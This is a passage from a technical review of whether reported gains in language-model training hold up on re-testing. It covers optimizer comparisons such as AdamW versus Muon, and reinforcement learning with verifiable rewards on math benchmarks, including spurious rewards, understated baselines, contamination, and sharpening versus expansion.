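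The 19.3-point gap between SGRPO and SimPO at 1.5 billion parameters shrank to 0.54 points when Li tested five of the methods on MATH. With 5,000 problems and an accuracy of about 27%, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the ranking on MATH means little. The models had trained only on GSM8K problems, and the differences in their GSM8K scores did not carry over to harder mathematics. On three tests of general reasoning, the methods' averages differed by only 0.47 points.

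The evidence at 7 billion parameters is weak. Li is the only author, all the models are from the Qwen 2.5 family, and the repeated runs at this size gave identical results because of the seed fault. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO's 3.6-point lead over SFT held across three seeds, which makes it one of the better-supported gains in the study. However, SGRPO used about 12 times as much GPU time, and Li did not test SFT with more time or tuning.

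### Optimizers and the weak AdamW baseline

Equal tuning is harder to arrange in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, because a single run can cost so much. The dispute here is about the optimizer, the rule that turns the measured error into changes to the parameters. The standard one is AdamW, which changes each parameter w by

w_new = w − η·m/(√v + ε) − η·λ·w

Here m is a running average of the gradient (the rate at which the error changes with the parameter), v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The learning rate is η, and the weight decay λ pulls the parameter towards zero.

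AdamW computes the update for each parameter separately, while Muon, the best-known alternative, computes it for a whole matrix of parameters at once. The running average of the gradients is a matrix M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ lists the strength of the update in each direction. Muon replaces M with an approximation of UVᵀ, so that all directions get about the same strength and a few large ones cannot dominate.

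Developers of new optimizers had often claimed that theirs were up to twice as fast as AdamW. In a study first posted in 2025, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten alternatives. They defined the speedup as

speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimizer needs

Many earlier papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. The best learning rate for their smallest model was 0.008, about 13 times the recipe's value. For some of the new optimizers, the poorly tuned AdamW baseline could account for the whole claimed speedup.

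Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, because giving them all the same settings would also have been unfair. AdamW, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.1, while Lion, a similar optimizer, needed about 0.6. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept the change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and stopped when no change did. They did this for models of up to about 500 million parameters, and later re-tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with model size or the amount of data. For models with 1.2 billion parameters, they predicted good settings from results on the smaller models.

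No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. Muon and SOAP, both matrix-based optimizers, were about 1.3 times as fast on the smaller models but about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, NAdamW, a slightly modified AdamW, did about as well. The lower loss also didn't clearly improve benchmark scores, which averaged 67.15% over ten tests for AdamW and 66.98% for Muon.

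Tuning the baseline does not make a comparison fair if another part of the experiment is faulty. The Sophia paper reported that its optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW with a tuned learning rate. But the code used in the experiments did not fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup for Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

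### Does the advantage survive in larger models?

Wen and colleagues predicted from their results that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed the trend behind this prediction in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*. They tuned four optimizers on a 190-million-parameter model and worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as the model grows. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and the related optimizer Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead scaled Muon's learning rate and weight decay in a way that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as efficient as AdamW at the largest size.

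Small tuning errors matter so much because the loss falls very slowly as computation increases. If the loss is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation and α is 0.05, then a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change in computation of about 0.02/0.05, or 40%. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore hide a 1.4-fold speedup or make one appear where none exists.

Qiu and colleagues tried doubling and halving their scaled settings, and neither change helped any of the four optimizers. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings for 1.2 billion parameters with a full search only for AdamW. Muon's settings may have been less well suited to that size, which would make 1.1 an underestimate. The two studies also used different data, and Qiu and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per parameter while Wen and colleagues trained on up to 160, so the disagreement is not settled.

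Three of the researchers behind the 1.1 figure later improved Muon with a technique called Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix and each update constant (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*). At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again about 10% more efficient than AdamW, and Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% more efficient. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball also reached a lower loss than AdamW, but the researchers had chosen the settings for both runs by hand.

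The largest test is NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, about 8 billion of them active for any one token, on up to trillions of tokens. SOAP and Muon consistently did better than AdamW, which is evidence against the prediction that Muon would fall behind. Their advantage was clearest with very large batches of up to 100 million tokens per update, where AdamW got worse while the other two remained stable.

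Khona and colleagues made the comparison fairer by matching the typical size of the three optimizers' updates. This takes less compute than a full search for each optimizer, but Qiu and colleagues argue that it is the wrong way to scale Muon's learning rate. If they are right, the matching may have worsened Muon's results, so it is unlikely to explain why Muon won.

Lower loss may bring better benchmark scores after all. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compares 1.2-billion-parameter models pretrained with either AdamW or Muon and then fine-tuned with AdamW. With the larger of two amounts of pretraining data, the Muon-pretrained model scored 30.8% on GSM8K, against 27.8% for the AdamW-pretrained model, and 33.3% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, against 27.0%. Each score is based on three seeds, but these varied only the fine-tuning,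 so the differences could partly reflect luck in pretraining. Still, they make it harder to conclude from the ten benchmarks in the earlier study that Muon's advantage has no practical value.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), some developers now use Muon for their main models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Their choice shows confidence in Muon, but it is not a controlled comparison with AdamW.

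The best-supported algorithmic gain among those re-tested here is that matrix-based optimizers need less training data. For models up to about 1.4 billion parameters, they reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.1 to 1.4, depending on how the researchers scaled the settings. The evidence for larger models supports an advantage but leaves its size uncertain. The general claim of a twofold speedup did not hold against a well-tuned baseline.

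### Counting time and tuning

An optimizer that needs less data can still take longer to train a model. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on two language models and two image models, starting each pair of runs from the same parameters. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 comparisons with equal data. By measured training time, Muon was still ahead on images, but AdamW was ahead on language. In the version tested, Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a better implementation kept the extra time for matrix-based optimizers below 10%, so the training-time result depends heavily on the software.

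Muon's performance also dropped more than AdamW's without tuning. With one setting picked at random from a fixed list, the expected shortfall on the validation measure was 13.66% for Muon and 7.52% for AdamW. A researcher who can do only one run may therefore get better results with AdamW, even if Muon performs better after a thorough search.

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms from the industry group MLCommons, includes a track that allows no tuning for individual tasks. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025) tested optimizers that set their own learning rate on eight AlgoPerf tasks involving images, text, speech and graphs. These optimizers did poorly with the default settings from their papers. The researchers then searched for a single configuration of each optimizer that worked well across all eight tasks.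 This helped considerably, but the best of the new optimizers still finished slightly behind NAdamW tuned by a similar search.

Kasimbeg and colleagues chose the settings on the same tasks they used for the final scores, so those scores may be too high for new tasks. But NAdamW had the same benefit, which makes the comparison fairer than one against an untuned baseline. Even the self-adjusting optimizers needed someone to decide how long to train, and the best length varied from task to task. Wen and colleagues summarise AlgoPerf's open competition as showing that matrix-based optimizers and the change that turns AdamW into NAdamW were both faster than AdamW, which agrees with their own results for language models.

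## How much of the reported gain in mathematical reasoning survives re-testing?

Many of the largest gains developers have reported for language models in mathematics come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as training with signals that a program can check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program rewards the ones with the right answer, and training makes similar solutions more likely.

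A popular algorithm for this, GRPO, compares solutions to the same problem. If solution i earns reward r_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its weight in training is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 2 of 8 solutions are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 8 are correct or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

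The AIME school competition became a standard test for models trained this way. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it. Each year also brings new problems that older models cannot have seen. But a year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points. For a model that solves 30% of them, the formula for noise from a limited number of items gives a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points.

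### Re-tests under the same conditions

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores change when the model stays the same. They ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024, 40 problems from the AMC 2023 contest, and 500 problems from the MATH dataset (MATH-500). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. Fifteen points is too high for a standard deviation, because independent attempts at the 30 AIME problems cannot give more than √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. It is probably the difference between the best and worst runs. When they later re-tested ten models with 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 were between 3.3 and 7.7 points. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a team that ran ten seeds and published the best score would overstate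 its model's accuracy by 7.7 points on average.

Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on five computer clusters moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, even though Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over several seeds. If they used ten seeds per cluster, as in most of their AIME tests, chance alone would explain a gap of only about 4 points between the best and worst cluster. Switching the testing software changed one model's score by 4.5 points and left another's unchanged.

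They then re-tested published models with the same hardware and software, using ten seeds for the small contests and three for the larger benchmarks. Some started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a family of small models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions generated by its much larger model R1. Others started from base models, which have only learned to predict text. The table gives some of the gains over the starting model, in percentage points. RL stands for reinforcement learning and SFT for supervised fine-tuning.

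| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | RL on R1-Distill-1.5B | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| STILL-3 | RL on R1-Distill-1.5B | +6.0 | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| DeepScaleR | RL on R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR | RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Oat-Zero | RL on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 | +15.1 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | RL on Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |
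| s1.1 | SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +6.7 | +13.7 | +3.7 |
| OpenThinker | SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +18.2 | +18.7 | +11.2 |

Among models that started from a distilled model, Hochlehnert and colleagues found robust gains only for DeepScaleR. They may have been too strict with some of the others. Their opening figure compares the gains with the spread of single runs, but an average over ten runs varies only about a third as much. STILL-3's lead of 6.0 points on AIME 2024 has a standard error of about 2.3, so more runs on the same 30 problems would probably confirm it. But its lead on AIME 2025 is only 1.7 points, which suggests that much of the gain would not carry over to other problems.

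Reinforcement learning on base models clearly improved scores on MATH-500. Open-Reasoner-Zero kept nearly all of its AIME 2024 gain on AIME 2025, but LIMR and Oat-Zero lost theirs, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting. The 2025 problems were also harder for these models, and the base model solved only 8.7% of them. The Qwen2.5 models came out between the two contests, so they could have seen the 2024 problems during pretraining but not the 2025 ones.

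The gains from supervised fine-tuning held up on AIME 2025, and Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that it is a more mature method than reinforcement learning. But the comparison does not isolate the training algorithm. Both s1.1 and OpenThinker were fine-tuned on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The small models trained with reinforcement learning had no such solutions to learn from during that training, only a program that marked their answers right or wrong.

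Tu and colleagues also re-tested several of these models on AIME 2024, averaging scores over 32 attempts per problem. Their results were much closer to those of Hochlehnert and colleagues than to the developers' figures.

| Model | Developers' score | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 34.7% | 31.5% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 37.0% | 38.5% |

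The starting model scored 28.7% in tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Measured from that score, the developers' figures imply gains of 18.0 points for Open-RS3, 10.6 for STILL-3 and 14.4 for DeepScaleR. On re-testing, Open-RS3 gained 1.0 point, so almost none of its implied gain survived. STILL-3 gained 6.0 points and DeepScaleR gained 8.3, a little over half of the implied gain in each case.

Of the 14 published scores that Tu and colleagues compared with their own tests, six were lower than the re-tested scores, including one by 6.4 points on AMC 2023. The comparison shows that scores depend heavily on test conditions. But because some scores rose on re-testing, and Tu and colleagues did not re-test the starting models in this comparison, it does not fully support their broader claim that gains shrink or disappear when conditions match.

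### When random rewards raise the score

Even a gain that survives re-testing may not come from what the training was supposed to teach. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 29.1 points by training it with GRPO. When they assigned rewards at random, the score still rose by 21.4 points. Similar rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

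Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a word. The gain is unexpected because random rewards do not depend on which solutions are correct, so one would expect their effects to cancel out. With a typical limit of 20%, rewards stop raising a word's probability once it is 20% above its old value, and stop lowering it once it is 20% below. Beyond either limit, only rewards that push the probability in the opposite direction still have an effect, and they tend to bring it back.

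For a word that already has a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.72 has any effect. Random rewards therefore tend to raise the probability of words that were already very likely, which reinforces the model's existing behavior.

One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math was to write code while solving a problem, without running it. Training with random and other uninformative rewards increased the share of solutions with code from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues' *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points. The model seems to answer correctly more often when it writes code, so strengthening the habit can raise its score even if it learns no mathematics.

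Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a much simpler problem, a choice between two actions with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards the action that was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, an older algorithm, did not. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipping with random rewards mainly changes entropy, which is how varied the model's output is. A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that a new reward or algorithm works, and Shao and colleagues recommend testing on several model families.

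### Understated baselines

In the 2025 essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu proposed incorrect baseline scores as a simpler explanation for results like these. They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards* and one that trained a model on a single example. Most of the papers reported a score before training that was well below the one in Qwen's own publications or in *A Sober Look*, which Prabhu co-wrote. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in those other tests.

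Ordinary ways to raise the untrained model's score include a suitable temperature, a token limit that lets the model finish its answer, a few solved examples in the prompt and a better program for extracting the answer from the output. If training mostly teaches the model to cope with a poor test set-up, these changes can produce the same gain without training.

The table applies their method to two of the papers. The last column is the score each paper reports after training minus the untrained model's score in *A Sober Look*, which is 64.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 51.7% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. All scores are for MATH-500.

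| Training | Before | After | Reported gain | Gain from the higher baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rewards, 7B | 49.4% | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Random rewards, 7B | 49.4% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| One training example, 1.5B | 36.0% | 73.6% | 37.6 | 21.9 |

The corrected gains in the last column compare scores from two different tests, so they are not re-measured gains. A better test set-up might also have raised the scores after training, in which case the corrected gains would be too small. Checking this requires running the same test before and after training. Hochlehnert and colleagues did this with three released models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found gains of 12.2 to 15.1 points on MATH-500. The corrected gain for correct rewards, 14.2 points, falls in that range. There is no comparable check for random rewards.

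The Spurious Rewards team replied that their findings held with several different prompts. Using Latin-style filler text as the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, and beat every existing prompt they tried, including the one from *A Sober Look*. This supports their argument that no single baseline score is the right one. It also supports Chandak and colleagues, because a meaningless change to the prompt raised the score almost as much as training with random rewards did.

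Baselines are low partly because base models often fail to finish their answers properly. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that up to about 40% of the answers from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended in repetition, as did about 20% of those from the 7B version, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model. The researchers acknowledge that this may explain much of the gain from rewarding format alone. But they report that a language model judge gave nearly the same accuracy as the usual scoring program, so the training had not merely moved correct answers to where the program looked. Training on one example also did better than putting solved examples in the prompt.

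The scoring program can also create or hide a difference between models, as in the comparison of DPO variants. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), one version of Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below another on MATH-500 with the standard scoring program, but 0.8 points below with Math-Verify, a more flexible program.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of a gain comes from the format of the answer. Many scoring programs look for the final answer in a box, which the model marks with a formatting command. Lyu took base models and the versions trained on mathematics, and scored the same outputs twice, once with published programs and once with a program that also accepts answers stated in ordinary text. The format gain is

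format gain = gain with the published program − gain with the flexible program

On free-form mathematics problems, the format gain was close to zero for programs that read only the box, because both versions boxed nearly all the answers they gave. It was much larger on multiple-choice questions from other subjects, which developers use to show that mathematical training transfers. For four pairs of 7B models, the average gain was 22.5 points with the published programs and only 4.0 with the flexible program. Across all these comparisons, the change of format accounted for 82% of the gain. When Lyu had language models read a sample of the answers instead, the figure was 77%.

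### Memorised problems

MATH-500 has been public for years, so a model may remember some of its problems and answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) examines whether this could explain the effect of random rewards. If the training were instead bringing out greater mathematical ability in Qwen than in Llama, random rewards should also help Qwen on problems it had never seen. The researchers tested the models for leaked problems and repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

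One way to detect memorised problems is to show a model the first part of each problem and check whether it can write the rest and give the correct answer. Qwen often could, while Llama failed. Tu and colleagues repeated the test with the first 80% of each problem and measured how often the model gave the correct answer.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.0% | 0.0% |
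| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 58.2% | 0.0% |
| A small Llama 3 model | 2.8% | 0.0% |

Scores drop on AIME 2025 partly because its problems are much harder than most in MATH-500, and a model that cannot solve a full problem will rarely solve a shortened one. The last fifth of an easy problem may also be easy to guess. To check whether Qwen is better at completing questions in general, Tu and colleagues used factual questions instead of mathematics and found no consistent advantage. Word-for-word completions are stronger evidence of memorization than correct answers. Given the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest exactly and then solved it.

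There is good evidence that Qwen models have seen many MATH-500 problems, but it does not show how much of any gain comes from memory. Contamination affects scores both before and after reinforcement learning, so it inflates the gain only if that training makes memorised answers easier to recall. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that it does, by activating shortcuts to those answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* tries to avoid contamination by training on datasets that are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources, but the model may still have memorised the test problems.

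### Giving every model the same practice

Hardt's essay on benchmarks warns that a model can gain an advantage from practice on problems similar to the test problems, even if it has never seen the test problems themselves. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and co-authors, including Hardt, call this "training on the test task". Unlike contamination, it is not improper, and removing copied problems from the training data does not prevent it.

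Their remedy, train-before-test, gives every model equal practice before testing, as the essay proposes. Suppose a base model scores 50% and its trained successor 75%. If practice raises them to 74% and 76%, most of the 25-point gap came from familiarity with the task. Wang and Heckel (2026) report in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that such training made model rankings more consistent across benchmarks and removed apparent gaps between newer and older models.

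The remedy needs suitable training data, which many reasoning benchmarks lack. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its MATH-500 score varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. They therefore designed a version that uses reinforcement learning on the test questions themselves:

1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
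2. It then answers the test questions many times without seeing the correct answers. For each question, the most common answer counts as correct, and the model gets a reward whenever it gives that answer.

Changing the single problem in the first step moved the MATH-500 score by less than 1 point. Wang and Heckel also trained on half of MATH-500 and tested on the other half to check whether the method merely fits the model to particular test questions. The scores on the two halves were nearly equal.

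They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math models and to versions that other researchers had trained for reasoning. According to the original papers, the trained 7B versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. After the extra training, the gap almost vanished, and the base model overtook several of the trained versions. Llama models showed a similar pattern. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead, which agrees with Hochlehnert and colleagues' finding that training on R1's solutions brings lasting gains.

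Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity rather than reasoning ability. But the 27-point gap comes from published scores, so understated baselines may account for some of it, and a fair test would correct those without any extra training.

The second problem is that Wang and Heckel's remedy closely resembles the training they are evaluating. In an early draft of *Spurious Rewards*, as Chandak and colleagues quote it, rewarding the most common answer raised the MATH-500 score by 26.5 points, against 28.8 with correct rewards. If such training does improve mathematical reasoning, Wang and Heckel's method will also improve the base model's reasoning, and that will close the gap. Their result shows that a base model can catch up with simple training, but not whether it does so through familiarity or ability. The result still weakens claims that a particular training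 recipe is special, because a simple one did about as well.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, also attribute conflicting results in this field to how well the model already fits the task. That would help explain why surprising methods work with Qwen on mathematics but fail elsewhere.

### Gains on newer problems

Problems published after a model's release rule out memorised answers. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with reinforcement learning, to the models they had started from. Yang used the same prompt and scoring for both models in each pair and ran each model eight times on every problem. The test contained 276 problems from mathematics contests, 213 from 2025 and 63 from February 2026, after all the models had been released.

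All 20 trained models scored higher than their starting models, with gains of 0.2 to 17.1 points and an average of 8.1. Three of the models also appear in *A Sober Look*. Open-RS3 gained 0.2 points, STILL-3 2.8 and DeepScaleR 8.1, the same order as in that paper. The Open-RS3 result means little because Yang cut off its solutions at about 4,000 tokens, the limit used in its training, when only 6% were finished.

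The token limit can also exaggerate a gain. ProRL v2, which gained the most, had learned to write shorter solutions. Within its limit of about 8,000 tokens, it finished 89% of its solutions, while its starting model finished 20%. With a higher limit, the starting model would have solved more problems. In nine of the other pairs, the starting model finished at least 90% of its solutions, so the limit had little effect on its score. The trained models in those nine pairs still gained 7.9 points on average.

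This is better evidence for reinforcement learning on distilled models than *A Sober Look* offered. JustRL-DeepSeek and RLinf, both trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, gained 13.6 and 10.9 points, more than DeepScaleR did, although the token limit accounts for part of both gains. For all five models with comparable settings, Yang's AIME 2025 scores were also within 4 points of the developers' own. But the gains were measured on the 2025 and 2026 problems combined, so they do not show how large the gain was on the 63 newest problems alone.

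*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports AIME 2026 results separately. With few attempts per problem, all three of its trained models beat the base model on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026. With 32 attempts per problem on AIME 2026, the base model solved 11 of the 30 problems, as many as one trained model and more than the other two, which solved 9 and 8. A difference of two or three problems is weak evidence, but results like this have led researchers to ask whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable.

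*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) provides another check on whether gains are due to luck. The researchers collected problems from seven mathematics benchmarks and removed any whose text matched a problem in six known training sets, which left 1,264. Among the problems that the base model rarely solved, independently trained models tended to improve on the same ones. Random variation would not produce this agreement. However, the researchers could check only the later training data, so the shared base model may have memorised some of these problems, which could explain the agreement.

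### Small models and large ones

Most of these re-tests used models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family, and the largest model had 32 billion. These results do not establish what reinforcement learning achieves at leading AI companies, which train much larger models with far more computation and on many more kinds of problems.

Some of the faults look different in larger models. In Lyu's study, answer format accounted for almost none of the gain of a 32-billion-parameter model, although that model's training recipe was also different. Tu and colleagues compared pairs of models on factual questions that both had attempted. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the versions trained for reasoning were no more accurate than the ordinary ones. DeepSeek-R1, which is many times larger, scored 34.6%, against 27.5% for the earlier DeepSeek-V3. These were not mathematics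 questions, and R1's training included more than reinforcement learning, so the 7-point difference doesn't show how much large-scale reinforcement learning adds in mathematics.

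## Does a model trained on its own answers learn anything new?

In self-training, a model writes solutions to problems, a filter keeps some of the solutions, and the model trains on those. The improved model can then start another round. STaR, a method from 2022, keeps the solutions whose final answer matches an answer key. Other methods have no answer key and keep the solutions that agree with the model's most common answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also trains a model on its own solutions, but it makes the wrong ones less likely instead of discarding them. Some self-improvement loops revise the model's prompts or the software around it instead of its parameters.

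### Sharpening and expansion

Sharpening means that a model becomes more reliable at problems it could already solve some of the time. Expansion means that it solves problems it never solved before. Both raise ordinary accuracy, so researchers use pass@k to tell them apart. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises p from 2% to 50%. Pass@1 rises by 48 points, but pass@256 was already 99.4% and can hardly rise further. If training instead raises p from zero to 2%, pass@1 rises by only 2 points, while pass@256 rises from zero to 99.4%. A higher pass@1 with an unchanged pass@256 therefore suggests sharpening, and a higher pass@256 suggests expansion.

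*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion strictly, as solving a problem that the original model could not solve in any number of attempts. No experiment can establish this, because a finite number of failures never proves that the original model's chance of success is zero. Researchers instead test whether the model can solve a problem within a fixed number of attempts.

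### The case for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, allowing each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. The table shows one training run with Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 821 competition problems outside its training set.

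| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME 2024, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved.

Lucky guesses could inflate these counts. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the AIME problems that the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The original model produced at least one sound solution for five of six such problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model did so for four of six. Programming problems, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing, showed the same pattern.

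They also tested distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts, so they concluded that distillation can teach a model to solve new problems, while current reinforcement learning only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Smaller experiments had similar results. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29 GSM8K problems after training that it had got wrong before. Without that training, the model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught models to solve puzzles by reasoning forwards, backwards or both ways, then applied reinforcement learning. Models taught one strategy improved only on the puzzles it suited, while the model taught both improved on all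 of them. Reinforcement learning helped that model choose between strategies, but did not teach the others the strategy they lacked.

### The case for expansion

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 does not rule out new abilities. During training, a model typically makes about eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's chance of success per attempt is roughly 1/8, so its pass@256 on that problem is 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 100%. More training on the problem cannot raise that score, but it makes the model's solutions less varied, which can leave the model unable to solve other problems.

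During training, the model began to solve some problems that it had originally failed 256 times in a row, but it stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Much of this loss came late. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When Yuan and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. This result is better evidence than the newly solved problems that training can expand what a model can solve, since the original model could have failed some of those problems by chance.

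*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making known steps more reliable can create a new ability. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete all 20 about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 95%, it will complete them 36% of the time. Under the strict definition this is sharpening, because the original model could have succeeded eventually. In a test of only a few hundred attempts it looks like expansion, so part of the dispute is about which definition to use.

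The other part is about the length of training. ProRL, a 2025 recipe, trains for longer and on more varied tasks than usual. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), its developers reported that it expanded what the model could solve on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of problem, but plateaued on others. *BroRL* (2025) also cites ProRL as showing that prolonged training can expand what a model solves. The evidence from standard training does not refute this. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the original model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained one solved 19, so the team cancelled a longer run. They had not tried ProRL's recipe, however, and left open whether it would have worked.

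### Comparing an untrained model with itself

Claims that a model's abilities have expanded often depend on counting the problems it gains or loses. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how many problems a model appears to gain or lose when it has not changed. As a null control, they ran an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as the trained models.

The untrained model first answered 200 MATH-500 problems twice, always choosing the most probable next word. This should give the same answers both times, but on the second run 6 problems changed from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong. If the model had been trained between the two runs, these changes could have been mistaken for evidence that training destroys more than it adds.

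Most of the changes came from how servers batch requests. The make-up of a batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. On one geometry problem, the two solutions matched for their first 1,523 characters, but one reached the correct answer of 180 and the other reached 120. When Xu and colleagues sent requests one at a time instead of 64 at once, the number of changed verdicts fell from 16 to 4 out of 200.

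A single answer is therefore too unstable to show whether a model can solve a problem. Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each problem and recorded the share that were correct. An unsolved problem counted as learned only if at least 59% of the answers were correct, and a solved one counted as lost only if fewer than 41% were. By this measure, the untrained model learned none of the 200 problems and lost one.

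### Why the usual expansion statistic fails

The usual way to measure expansion starts with the problems that the original model never solved in k attempts and calculates

expansion rate = number with at least m correct answers after training / number with none before

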